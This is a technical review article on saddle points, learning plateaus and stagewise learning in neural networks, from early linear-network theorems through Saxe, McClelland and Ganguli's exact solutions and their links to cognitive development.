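# Saddle-to-saddle dynamics and stagewise learning in neural networks

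## Plateaus and saddle points: what was known by 2008

Saddle-to-saddle dynamics is a pattern in neural network training in which the training error stays almost flat for a long stretch, drops quickly, then flattens again, sometimes several times. The name comes from the explanation that the network passes close to a saddle point during each plateau. A saddle point is a setting of the network's weights where the slope of the error is zero but moving in some direction would still lower the error. Researchers began to work this out in the late 1980s, on networks small enough to analyze by hand.

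The pattern bears on how general abilities arise. Suppose some compact mechanism, a "reasoning core", improves a network's problem-solving across many domains. Whether such a mechanism exists is a separate question. If a network could acquire one, whether training would reach it in one quick step or gradually depends on how training behaves near saddle points, and also on what "quick" means, which is not obvious.

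### A saddle with two weights

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by means of adjustable numbers, its weights. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and training consists of lowering it. The standard method is gradient descent. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves all the weights a small distance the other way. As the steps shrink towards zero, the path of the weights becomes a smooth curve called gradient flow, which obeys the differential equation

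dθ/dt = −∂L/∂θ,

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and t for training time. Most of the theory uses this idealisation. Training also needs a starting point, the initialization, which is usually a set of small random numbers.

The loss is like the height of a landscape over the space of possible weights. At a critical point the gradient is zero, so gradient flow that starts exactly there never moves. A critical point is a local minimum if no nearby point is lower, and a global minimum if no point anywhere is lower. A saddle point is a critical point with lower ground in some directions and higher ground in others, like a mountain pass.

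Two weights are enough to make one. Take a chain in which the input passes through a weight *b*, then through a weight *a*, with nothing else in between, and ask the network to return the number 1 when it receives the number 1. The loss is

L = (1 − ab)² / 2.

Every pair of weights with *ab* = 1 solves the task, so the solutions form a curve. The only other critical point is the origin, *a* = *b* = 0, where the loss is 1/2. The origin is a saddle because moving away from it with *a* = *b* makes the product *ab* positive and lowers the loss, while moving away with *a* = −*b* makes the product negative and raises the loss.

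Gradient flow on this loss gives da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab). Near the origin the product *ab* is negligible, so da/dt ≈ b and db/dt ≈ a. The sum *a* + *b* then grows in proportion to e^t, while the difference *a* − *b* shrinks in proportion to e^(−t). The weights therefore leave the saddle exponentially fast, but they start so small that the loss barely changes at first. If both weights grow tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, the loss falls by only 2 per cent.

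Some arithmetic shows what this does to the loss curve. With both weights starting at 0.01, the loss is still at nine-tenths of its initial height at time 3.1 and has fallen to a hundredth of it by time 5.7. With both starting at 0.0001, the same two moments come at 7.8 and 10.3. The wait has more than doubled, but the drop takes about 2.6 units of time in either case. Smaller initial weights buy a longer plateau and leave the fall after it unchanged. (If *a* and *b* start exactly opposite, the flow runs straight into the saddle and stays there. A random start almost never lands on that line, though it can land near it, and then the weights first approach the saddle and afterwards move away.)

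The same growth occurs in networks with many weights. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show that small weights in a two-layer linear network grow exponentially along each pattern in the data, at a rate set by that pattern's strength. The full learning curve for such networks was not known until 2013.

### Linear networks: saddles but no traps

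In the 1980s, the main worry about gradient descent was local minima. Simulations suggested that training seldom got stuck in a bad one, but nobody had a proof for any multilayer network. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, gave a proof for linear networks.

Their network has *n* inputs, *n* outputs and a layer of *p* hidden units (intermediate neurons) between them, with *p* no larger than *n*. Each hidden unit only adds up its weighted inputs, with no nonlinearity, so the whole network amounts to one matrix W = AB, where B holds the weights into the hidden layer and A the weights out of it. Such a network can compute nothing beyond what linear regression can, but its error landscape is more complicated. The squared error is a simple bowl in B when A is held fixed, and in A when B is held fixed. When both vary, the error is no longer bowl-shaped,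 because the two sets of weights multiply each other. The two-weight chain above is the case *n* = *p* = 1.

Baldi and Hornik listed every critical point. They took the best unrestricted linear prediction of the outputs and split its covariance matrix into eigenvectors: independent patterns, each with an eigenvalue λ that gives the amount of error a network removes by learning it. (Later work uses the closely related term "mode".) Assuming that the eigenvalues all differ, each critical point of full rank corresponds to a choice of *p* patterns out of the *n*, with error

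E = tr Σ_YY − (the sum of the chosen λ's),

where tr Σ_YY is the error of a network that outputs only zeros. The choice of the *p* largest is the global minimum, unique up to a harmless rescaling of A against B. All other choices are saddles, and so are the critical points at which the network expresses fewer than *p* patterns.

In a made-up example, a network with two hidden units has four patterns to learn, with strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1, and its error is the sum of the strengths of the patterns it has not learned. A network that has learned no patterns is at a saddle with error 15. One that has learned only the strongest pattern is at another saddle, with error 7, and one that has learned the two strongest is at the minimum, with error 3. Counting every choice of at most two patterns, ten input-output maps are saddles, each a partly learned solution, and only one is a minimum.

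The 1989 theorem therefore already showed the staircase of saddles in the loss landscape, but it doesn't describe which of the ten saddles training comes near, in what order, or for how long. Baldi and Hornik noted that gradient descent could get stuck at a saddle, but thought this unlikely in practice because the usual algorithm updates the weights after one or a few examples and so departs from the true gradient. Baldi was more cautious in a conference paper from the same period. He noted that saddles with lower error have fewer directions of escape, and that only further simulations could show how much this mattered.

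The two authors also claimed that the main features of the landscape carry over to linear networks with several hidden layers. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, finally proved that every local minimum is global at any depth. He also found that networks with more than one hidden layer have some saddles where the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has no negative eigenvalue. The loss still decreases in some directions from these saddles, but the second derivatives don't reveal which ones. A chain of three weights with loss (1 − abc)²/2 has such a saddle at the origin. The added depth can make the plateau much longer. If all three weights start at 0.01, they take about 100 units of time to reach a sizeable value, while the chain of two takes about 5.

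### Hidden units that start out alike

Linear networks are a special case, and the plateaus that troubled practitioners arose in nonlinear ones. Saad and Solla (1995), in *Online Learning in Soft Committee Machines*, used statistical physics to analyse a nonlinear network called a soft committee machine. It has one hidden layer, whose units respond smoothly to their inputs, and its output is the unweighted sum of their responses. Training adjusts only the weights from the inputs to the hidden units. A "student" machine with K hidden units learns to imitate a "teacher" machine with M hidden units, using random inputs that the teacher has labelled.

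The student sees each example once, so the number of examples plays the role of time. When the number of inputs is very large, the randomness averages out, leaving a small set of differential equations for the overlaps, which measure how far each student unit points in the same direction as each teacher unit and each of the other student units. The solution covers any number of hidden units in student and teacher, and it becomes exact as the number of inputs grows. *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, by the same two authors, also presents this solution.

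The error first falls quickly and then stalls. *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks* describes the stall as a symmetric phase, in which the student's hidden units are nearly identical. All units contribute to the output with the same weight, so early on each reduces the error most easily by moving towards a blend of all the teacher's units. Once there, they duplicate one another, and the student does little better than a machine with a single distinct unit. Further progress requires specialisation, with each student unit taking on a different teacher unit. The gradient towards specialisation is proportional to the existing differences between the units, which are tiny.

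This is the two-weight saddle again, with the difference between units in place of *a* + *b*. Small differences grow exponentially away from the symmetric state, and the plateau lasts until they are large enough to affect the error. Here, though, the weights start elsewhere and reach the saddle during training, so the plateau is much harder to dismiss as an accident of tiny initial weights. The result is limited in that it assumes random inputs without structure, a fixed output layer, and a number of inputs large enough for averages to hold.

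### Small networks inside large ones

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, which appeared in a journal the following year, found a general reason why nonlinear networks should have such places, one that needs no assumption about the data. They considered networks with one hidden layer, one output and a smooth activation function such as tanh. Suppose a network with H − 1 hidden units is at a critical point, such as the best setting that a network of that size can reach. It can be built into a network with H hidden units in two ways without changing what it computes.

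One way is to copy a hidden unit. The copy has the same input weights as the original, and the two split the original's output weight into fractions λ and 1 − λ, so their combined contribution to the output is unchanged. The gradient with respect to each copy's weights is equal or proportional to the old gradient, which was zero. The larger network is therefore also at a critical point for any λ, and these points form a line as λ varies. The other way is to add an idle unit, whose input and output weights are all zero. This also gives a line of critical points, because the unit's bias (a constant added to its input) can take any value.

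Fukumizu and Amari then classified these critical points. Those with an idle unit are always saddles. For those with copied units, the type depends on a matrix computed from the data and the smaller network's remaining errors. If the matrix has eigenvalues of both signs, the whole line consists of saddles. If all are positive, the points with λ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest are saddles; if all are negative, the reverse is true. In the last two cases, moving the weights along the line can take the network from a local minimum to a saddle without changing the function it computes.

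They believed this was a cause of severe plateaus. The weights converge to the stretch of minima from all nearby directions. Updates from single examples then move them randomly along the line, where the loss is constant, until they reach the part made of saddles and escape to lower loss. To test the idea, they trained a network with two inputs and three hidden units on 100 examples, starting close to the best solution for two hidden units. The error barely changed for about 50,000 passes through the data and then fell steeply. Two of the hidden units had nearly identical weights throughout the plateau, and their weights diverged when the error dropped.

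The simulation shows that such a line can delay training. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training reaches one, because the authors placed the network there. They also had to search for suitable data, since the matrix had eigenvalues of both signs in many of their trials. With more than one output, the line consists only of saddles. They left open whether embedded saddles are the sole cause of plateaus. The embedding itself, however, is a theorem that holds for any smooth loss, and Zhang and colleagues later extended it to convolution and attention. It implies that a smaller network's best solution always corresponds to a point where the gradient of a larger network is zero.

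Over the next decade, Amari's group described these places geometrically. An overview by Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) and Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari's later *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities* both attribute plateaus to regions where the Fisher information matrix degenerates. This matrix measures how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in the weights. It degenerates where two units coincide or one is idle, because some weight changes then have no effect on the output. Fukumizu and Amari had suggested a possible remedy, the natural gradient, which multiplies each step by the inverse of the matrix and so enlarges the movements that lead away from the saddle. If it works as they hoped, the length of a plateau depends on the algorithm as well as the landscape, and a different optimiser could reach the same solution sooner.

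Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, review a 2014 numerical survey of the loss landscapes of deep and recurrent networks. As in linear networks, critical points with high error were typically saddles and seldom local minima. A network that has stopped improving at a high loss is therefore more likely to be near a saddle, which it can eventually leave, than stuck in a local minimum.

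### A test for true stages

Jean Piaget held that children's thinking develops in stages, with abrupt transitions between them. In the 1980s James McClelland and others proposed neural networks, then often called parallel distributed processing (PDP) networks, as models of that development. This led psychologists to a similar question, whether a network that improves by many small adjustments of its weights can pass through stages.

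The favourite test case was the balance scale. A child sees a scale with weights on pegs at various distances from the middle and says which side will go down. According to Robert Siegler's analysis, children first compare only the number of weights on each side (Rule I). Later they also consider distance, but only when the numbers are equal (Rule II). McClelland's 1989 network learned the task from examples and seemed to follow a similar course.

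It is hard to tell from a steep curve whether such a course contains real transitions. Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004) recount in *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory* that the psychologist Charles Brainerd objected in 1978 that nobody could tell a discontinuity from a continuous acceleration, and that Piaget's prediction was therefore untestable. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992) answered in *Stagewise Cognitive Development* with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems whose resting state jumps when a control variable changes smoothly.

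Such a system has two stable states over some range of the control variable. As the variable rises, the system stays in the lower state until that state ceases to exist, then jumps to the upper one. As the variable falls, the system stays in the upper state for longer and jumps down at a lower value. This lag, called hysteresis, is one of several signs known as catastrophe flags. Others include spurts in development and test scores that cluster around two values with few in between. There is no obvious reason why a merely fast change would show hysteresis, so the flags seemed to answer Brainerd's objection.

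Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated McClelland's balance-scale simulations and applied tests derived from catastrophe theory to the network's performance. They found no evidence of stage transitions, although similar analyses of children's data had found such evidence. A second simulation used discrimination-shift problems, in which the learner sorts stimuli and the correct way of sorting then changes. The network behaved as if it had learned direct links between stimuli and responses, not a rule. They concluded that PDP networks change continuously, whereas children change in stages.

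That verdict concerns one small architecture on two tasks. Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, concluded that networks that add hidden units as they learn recover some of the children's rules but never master torque, the product of weight and distance. Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, gave a more damaging reply, which challenged the flags themselves. They used an experiment by Jansen and van der Maas in which 314 children answered a series of problems where the difference in distance first grew and then shrank. McClelland's original network already reproduced two flags from that study, the clustering of scores and the gap between the clusters. Schapiro and McClelland then added noise and let the network's attention to distance shift in response to its own answers.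 The modified network also showed hysteresis in 2.0 per cent of test sessions, compared with 2.2 per cent of the children, and sudden jumps in 5.2 per cent of sessions, compared with 8.3 per cent of the children.

That network has no discontinuities. Its sensitivity to distance rose gradually, and most of its jumps were small, as were most of the children's. A few children made larger jumps than the model usually produced, so it remains an open question whether children go through real transitions. But the flags are weaker evidence of a discontinuity than their advocates had supposed, and part of Brainerd's objection still holds.

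### Three meanings of "sudden"

The dispute over the balance scale conflated three claims that are worth distinguishing, because the same confusion can arise over a reasoning core.

Under gradient flow on a smooth loss, the loss cannot jump during training, because the weights follow a continuous path and the loss varies continuously with them. (Real training takes finite steps, so a large step can skip intermediate values.) Jumps can occur, however, as the size of the training set varies. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998), in *Phase transitions in soft–committee machines*, calculated the equilibrium state of a soft committee machine as a function of training set size. With two hidden units, specialisation sets in continuously at a critical size, but with three or more it appears in a jump. This result compares the equilibrium states of separate machines, each with a different amount of data,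 rather than the states one machine passes through during training.

The saddles produce a fast but continuous rise. In the two-weight chain, *ab* passes through every value between its start and 1, so weights saved often enough would include a half-finished state. The chain would also show no hysteresis, because the plateau lies beside an unstable point and there is no second stable state to fall back to. How abrupt the rise appears depends on the length of the wait before it. A drop in loss that lasts 2.6 units of time is conspicuous after a wait of 3 and looks vertical after a wait of 300. If a reasoning core arrived in this way, partial versions of it would exist during training. Whether anyone saw them would depend on how long the drop lasted compared with the time between inspections.

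Other rises look fast only because of how they are measured. While the loss of the two-weight chain is flat, the logarithm of its weights grows at a steady rate. If the chain passed a test once *ab* exceeded 0.5, its result would jump from fail to pass even though *ab* grows continuously. The balance-scale studies scored answers as right or wrong, which likewise makes a gradual increase in sensitivity look abrupt. Schapiro and McClelland point to experiments by Wilkening and Anderson that let children give graded responses to similar problems. Those children used a smooth, weighted combination of weight and distance, which Siegler's discrete rules describe less well.

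## Deep linear networks solved exactly, 2013 to 2019

Baldi and Hornik's theorem left open which saddles training comes near and how long it stays there. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) answered both questions for deep linear networks, which are linear networks with one or more hidden layers, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They derived a short formula for how a network learns each pattern in its data. When the network learns a pattern depends on the pattern's strength, the size of the starting weights and the number of layers.

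### From two matrices to one equation

Take a network with one hidden layer, whose output for an input x is W₂W₁x. Here W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it. The loss is the squared difference between the outputs and the targets y. If the learning rate (the size of each training step) is so small that the weights hardly change during one pass through the data, the effects of single examples average out and the weights obey

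τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ_yx − W₂W₁Σ_x)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σ_yx − W₂W₁Σ_x)W₁ᵀ.

The matrix Σ_x holds the correlations among the inputs, and Σ_yx holds the correlations between inputs and targets. Learning depends on the data only through these two matrices, so two datasets with the same correlations give the same learning curve. The constant τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate and sets the unit of time. The bracket is the remaining error. Each layer changes in proportion to that error multiplied by the other layer's weights, so when the weights in both layers are small, both layers change slowly.

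These equations are cubic in the weights, and nobody can solve them easily from an arbitrary start. Saxe and his co-authors simplified them by assuming whitened inputs, meaning inputs that preprocessing has made uncorrelated and equally variable, so that Σ_x is the identity matrix. All the structure of the task then sits in Σ_yx. The singular value decomposition, which exists for every matrix, splits it into a sum:

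Σ_yx = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each q is a pattern across the inputs, and each p is a pattern across the outputs. A q and its matching p form a mode. The singular value s is the mode's strength, meaning how strongly the data link the two patterns. The input patterns are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output patterns, which makes the modes independent. For whitened inputs, the eigenvalue λ in Baldi and Hornik's theorem is s².

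The hidden layer handles each mode through two lists of weights. The vector a_α carries input pattern α into the hidden units, and b_α carries the hidden units' activity to output pattern α. The network expresses the mode with strength a_α·b_α, and

τ da_α/dt = (s_α − a_α·b_α) b_α − Σ_{γ≠α} (a_α·b_γ) b_γ,

with a matching equation for b_α. The first term is cooperative: the two vectors of one mode lengthen each other and turn towards each other until their product equals s_α. The sum that follows is competitive, since it pushes apart modes that use the same combination of hidden units.

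Competition is what makes the general problem hard, so the authors chose a start without any. They gave every mode its own direction in the space of hidden units, perpendicular to all the others, with a_α and b_α both pointing along it. The competitive terms are then zero, and they stay zero, because each vector only ever moves along its own line. Weight settings of this kind form an invariant manifold, a set that gradient flow never leaves once it is on it. Each mode reduces to two numbers, the lengths *a* and *b*:

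τ da/dt = b(s − ab), τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

This is the two-weight chain again, with *s* in place of 1. On the invariant manifold, a network with thousands of weights is a bundle of such chains that run side by side without touching. The quantity a² − b² never changes during training, so weights that both start near zero remain nearly equal once they have grown. Setting *a* = *b* and writing *u* for the product *ab* gives

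τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

and the solution, for a mode that starts at strength u₀, is

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

The curve is S-shaped. While *u* is far below *s* it grows exponentially at rate 2s/τ, and as it nears *s* it levels off. Solving for time instead,

t = (τ/2s) ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ].

The learned strength of a mode takes about (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε) to grow from a small value ε to *s* − ε. The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is of order τ/*s*, and the network learns a mode twice as strong in roughly half the time.

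*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) recounts that Fukumizu had already solved the case of one hidden layer exactly in 1998, for starting weights that satisfy a "balanced" condition on the two layers. His condition does not involve the data, whereas the 2013 solution requires starting weights aligned with the data. The usual random weights satisfy neither condition. The advantages of the 2013 solution are that it gives the timing of each mode directly and extends to any number of layers.

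### Without a hidden layer

A linear network with a single weight matrix can compute everything that W₂W₁ can. It learns quite differently. The strength *b* of a mode in such a shallow network obeys τ db/dt = s − b, so that

b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) + b₀e^(−t/τ).

With a single weight matrix, a mode grows fastest at the start, when it is furthest from its final strength, so there is no plateau. Starting from zero, every mode reaches half its final strength at 0.69τ, so strong modes are not learned before weak ones. The plateaus of the two-matrix network therefore come from multiplying one set of small weights by another, not from the difficulty of representing the task.

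The modes also decouple for some inputs that are not whitened. In an appendix, Saxe and colleagues showed that the inputs can vary more in some directions than in others, provided that those directions match the input patterns of the modes. If the input varies by an amount *d* along a mode's pattern, the mode settles at *s/d* instead of *s*, but its early growth still has rate 2*s*/τ. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a later cognitive modelling paper that uses the same solutions, contrasts this with the shallow network, where the variance of the inputs does determine the speed of learning. The formula no longer applies when the inputs' directions of variation do not match the modes' input patterns.

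### How far apart the steps are

Suppose τ = 1 and a task has three modes, with strengths 2, 1 and 0.5. The table shows, for two starting strengths, when each mode reaches half its final strength and the interval over which it climbs from 10 to 90 per cent of that strength.

| Mode strength | Start 10⁻⁶: half height | Start 10⁻⁶: 10–90% rise | Start 0.01: half height | Start 0.01: 10–90% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
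| 2 | 3.6 | 3.1 to 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 to 1.9 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 5.8 to 8.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.9 to 15.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 to 6.1 |

With the tiny start, each rise ends before the next begins. The loss, taken as half the sum of the squared gaps (s − u)², starts at 2.63, falls to a plateau near 0.63, then to one near 0.13, and finally approaches zero. On each plateau the network has learned some of the modes and almost nothing of the rest, so it is close to one of Baldi and Hornik's saddles. The earlier example with two hidden units and four patterns had ten saddles. If the weights start small enough, training passes near only two of them before it reaches the minimum, first the one with nothing learned and then the one with only the strongest pattern learned.

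With the larger initialization, the rises take as long as before (1.1, 2.2 and 4.4 units of time), but they overlap. The loss briefly falls faster and faster, then more and more slowly, with no plateau. The network, the task and the order of learning are the same, but the second loss curve alone doesn't show that the network learned three separate things.

Weaker modes arrive later and rise more slowly, because the waiting time and the rise time both scale as 1/s. The rise therefore takes about the same fraction of the waiting time for each of the three modes. The steepest rate at which a mode lowers the loss is proportional to s³, so halving the strength makes the drop one-eighth as steep at its steepest point. In the example with the tiny start, the third drop at its steepest is only about one and a half times as steep as the flattest part of the first plateau, so a distinct late step can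 be hard to see in a loss curve drawn on an ordinary scale.

The formula also shows when the steps are separate. If one mode is twice as strong as another, the weaker one starts its rise after the stronger has finished if the starting strength is below roughly 1/3,000 of the stronger mode's. For two modes that differ by only 10 per cent, the starting strength would have to be around 10⁻²¹, which is smaller than anyone would use. Real data often contain many modes of similar strength, and in a network with one hidden layer their steps merge into a single slope. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) worked out the extreme case, a very large network that learns a continuous range of strengths from a random start. The network still learns the strongest modes first, but in one continuous process without separate steps.

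### More layers, longer waits

The same construction works for any number of weight matrices, as long as the output patterns of each layer match the input patterns of the next. A mode is then a chain of L numbers. If they all start equal, their product *u* obeys

τ du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u).

With L = 2 this is the earlier equation. With three matrices it becomes

τ du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u).

For a mode of strength 1, this is the chain of three weights described earlier. Its plateau is long because the power 4/3 makes growth very slow while *u* is small. Starting from a product of 10⁻⁶, the mode takes 99 units of time to reach half height, about fourteen times the 6.9 it takes with two matrices. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes nearly the same time in both cases, 2.0 units with three matrices and 2.2 with two.

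Depth also changes how the mode grows before the step. In the two-matrix network it grows at a steady exponential rate from the start, and nine-tenths of the way to the half-height time it has reached 20 per cent of its final strength. In the three-matrix network it has reached less than a tenth of 1 per cent at the same fraction of its own half-height time. Its exponential growth rate also rises along the way, so extrapolating from an early measurement of that rate would predict the step far too late.

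Depth also separates the learning times of modes with similar strengths. With two matrices, modes of strength 1 and 0.91, again starting from 10⁻⁶, reach half height at times 6.9 and 7.5, and their rises overlap almost entirely. With three matrices, they reach half height at 99 and 109, and each rise takes about 2 units, leaving a plateau in between. The starting size also matters more with three matrices. Making every weight ten times smaller delays a strength-1 mode by about 2.3 units in the two-matrix network, but makes the wait ten times longer in the three-matrix network.

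Saxe and colleagues found that the extra learning delay over a two-matrix network stays finite as depth goes to infinity, provided the learning rate is set to the best stable value at each depth. The delay is of order s/ε, where ε is the starting strength, so it is small only if the modes start at a sizeable strength. For s = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, their formulas imply that the infinitely deep network learns about 36,000 times more slowly than the two-matrix one.

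With suitable starting weights, the learning time of a deep linear network does not keep growing with depth. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli trained linear networks with between 2 and 99 weight matrices on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. When the starting weights lay on the invariant manifold, with an initial mode strength of 0.001, learning time levelled off as depth increased. It kept growing when the networks started from ordinary random weights, scaled so that signals keep their average size from layer to layer. When each layer started as a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates its input without stretching it, learning time stayed constant. Multiplying many ordinary random matrices greatly amplifies a few directions and shrinks almost all the others to nearly nothing, so most modes start with a tiny strength. A product of orthogonal matrices has no such weak directions. The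 long plateau of a deep network therefore depends on both its depth and its starting weights, and a different choice of starting weights can remove it without changing the task or the architecture.

### The formula against simulations

"Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks" (2013) compared the two-matrix solution with simulated training. The task had 32 mutually perpendicular input patterns, each paired with a vector of 1,000 features. A branching process on a five-level tree generated the features, so inputs on nearby branches had similar features. The simulations used a linear network, trained from small random weights that do not lie on the invariant manifold, and a nonlinear network with tanh hidden units. For the tanh network, the strength of each mode was measured from the correlations between the network's inputs and outputs during training.

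They plotted seven of the modes, from the strongest to nearly the weakest. In both networks, the strong modes rose first and the curves were S-shaped, as the formula predicted. The researchers called the formula a reasonable approximation. Over 100 random starts, they also measured how far the time of half learning differed from the prediction. They attributed the delays to competition between modes and, in the tanh network, to the flattening of the nonlinearity.

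The result for the linear network is good evidence that the special initial weights are not essential. Competition pushes the modes into separate directions early, while they are still small, and after that they behave as the formula assumes. Later work studied why this happens from random weights and what can be proved about it. The tanh result is weaker evidence, because a linear network can fit any targets when the inputs are perpendicular, so the task did not require the nonlinearity, and because tanh is nearly linear when the weights are small. The paper says that the agreement is likely to depend on the problem and that its solutions should lose accuracy once a network enters its nonlinear regime.

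### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

Psychologists had observed that children usually learn broad distinctions, such as animal and plant, before fine ones, such as bird and fish. Simulated nonlinear networks had learned in the same order, but it was hard to tell from the simulations why. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018; journal version 2019), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived this order from the equation for a single mode.

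Their smallest example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network receives an item and has to produce its properties. One property belongs to all four, one only to the animals (they can move), and one only to the plants (they have roots). Each item also has a property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Written as a table of ones and zeros, these data have four modes. The half-height times below follow from the formula with τ = 1 and the authors' starting strength of 0.0001. (The authors multiplied the table by a constant, which mainly changes the unit of time.)

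| Mode | Strength | Half height at | Share in "salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items have in common | 2.65 | 1.9 | +0.25 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.8 | +0.25 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 4.6 | −0.5 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 4.6 | 0 |

The network first learns the properties that all the items share, then separates animals from plants, and later distinguishes the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. This order arises without a curriculum because broader distinctions account for more of the data, so their modes are stronger and grow faster. A shallow network trained on the same data would learn all four modes at the same rate.

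The researchers proved a general version for data from a branching process like the one in their 2013 simulations. The items are at the tips of a tree, and each feature starts at the root with one of two values and has a small chance of flipping along each branch. Each mode corresponds to a distinction at one level of the tree, and modes are weaker at levels closer to the tips. If every branch splits into the same number of branches, the learning time grows exponentially with the level. The network's hidden layer cannot separate two neighbouring items before it has separated the groups they belong to.

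The theorem establishes that the network learns strong modes first. It learns broad distinctions first only when they are the strong ones, and the paper gives an example where they are not. If groups at some lower level are sharply opposed, so that a feature's presence in one group makes it less likely in the next, the distinction between those groups strengthens and the broader ones weaken.

Some structure is too weak for the network to learn however long it trains. One example is a category hidden in noise, where a set of items has certain features with a higher probability than the background rate. The network recovers the category only if a quantity called its coherence exceeds 1. Coherence increases with the number of items and features in the category and with the contrast against the background, and it decreases with the size of the whole dataset. In a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600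 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features is just large enough to be recovered at a moderate contrast. This threshold is a property of the data, like the critical training set sizes of Biehl's committee machines.

As a network learns more modes, it generalises new facts more narrowly. Suppose someone stops training after some of the modes have formed, then teaches the network that the canary has a new property by adjusting only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. How strongly the network then predicts the property for another item depends on how similar that item is to the canary in the hidden layer. In the four-item example, after the first mode the network predicts the property at full strength for every item. After the second, it still does so for the salmon, but only at 21 per cent for the oak. Once it has learned all the modes, the figures are 37 per cent for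 the salmon and 14 per cent for the oak. Children's generalisations narrow with age in a similar way.

### False beliefs between the steps

Children sometimes hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, for instance that worms have bones. In the solved network, such beliefs follow from the order in which the network learns its modes. They would be puzzling if learning were a steady accumulation of facts.

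The last column of the table shows each mode's share of the prediction for whether a salmon can fly. The correct value is 0, because no example pairs the salmon with flying, and the four shares add up to 0. But the network learns them at different times. The first mode raises the prediction to 0.25, since a quarter of all items fly. The second adds almost as much again, since half of the animals fly. With the strengths and starting size above, the prediction reaches about 0.43 between the second and third transitions, before the contrast between canary and salmon brings it back down.

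The total loss falls throughout. Gradient descent follows the path that reduces the error over all items and properties fastest, which makes a few answers worse while improving many. The false belief lasts for an estimated τΔ ln(s/ε)/s², where Δ is the difference in strength between the mode that creates the error and the mode that corrects it. Smaller starting weights therefore prolong it. In a shallow network that starts from zero, the shares grow in proportion and cancel at every moment, so the error about salmon never arises.

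Anyone who looks for stages by testing a network on individual questions should expect some scores to fall before they rise. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, found a more drastic version of this in classification. When networks start from very small weights, their accuracy can rise while the loss is still flat, then drop substantially, and recover only after the loss begins to fall. They saw this in deep linear networks, in nonlinear networks trained on MNIST, and in a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs. They did not see it in a linear network with a single weight matrix trained on MNIST.

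In two-matrix linear networks, the drop in accuracy again comes from modes growing at unequal rates. At first the outputs are tiny, but they contain all the modes in roughly the right proportions, and the largest output already tends to indicate the correct class. The strongest modes then grow exponentially and dominate the others, which makes the ranking of the classes less accurate. Accuracy recovers when the remaining modes catch up. For one artificial task, Gusev and colleagues prove that in the limit of vanishing starting weights, accuracy rises to 100 per cent, falls to 0, then returns to 100 per cent and stays there. Small starting weights alone do not guarantee the drop. A two-matrix network that learns to permute a set of symbols keeps its early accuracy because all the modes of a permutation are equally strong. Networks with more layers can show the drop even on that task. For nonlinear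 networks, Gusev and colleagues offer their explanation as a heuristic supported by measurements.

A network's behaviour can therefore change while its loss is flat, and a rise in accuracy during a plateau may not last. In the 2018 solution, an item's position along a mode in the hidden layer is proportional to √u, so when the output expresses 1 per cent of a mode, the hidden layer already expresses 10 per cent of it. Measurements of internal structure would show the same transition somewhat earlier than measurements of the outputs.

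### What the solutions take for granted

Saxe and colleagues describe their solution as one for learning from a blank slate. It requires a learning rate well below 1/(s₁P), where s₁ is the strength of the strongest mode and P is the number of examples. The two layers must also start with roughly equal strength in each mode, and the modes must be nearly decoupled. Small random initial weights approximately meet the last two conditions.

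The exact solutions do not describe learning in a network that already knows a good deal, because such a network does not meet their assumptions. Its layers may contribute unequally to a mode, and its modes may overlap strongly in the hidden units, so learning can look very different. The solutions therefore give better support for explanations of plateaus at the start of training than for explanations of a plateau before a skill that a network acquires late. In the worked examples, the weak modes are also learned late, but they grow from the start of training, independently of the modes learned before them. The solutions do not cover a skill that becomes learnable only after the network has acquired another.

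Linearity is the most serious restriction. The paper lists several kinds of thinking that a linear network cannot capture, including context-dependent computation, deducing causal structure, and tracking who plays which role in an event. These are close to what most people mean by reasoning. One can still ask what would follow if a reasoning core behaved like a single mode, but only as an analogy, because no linear network could contain such a core.

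## From special starting weights to a general mechanism, 2019 to 2026

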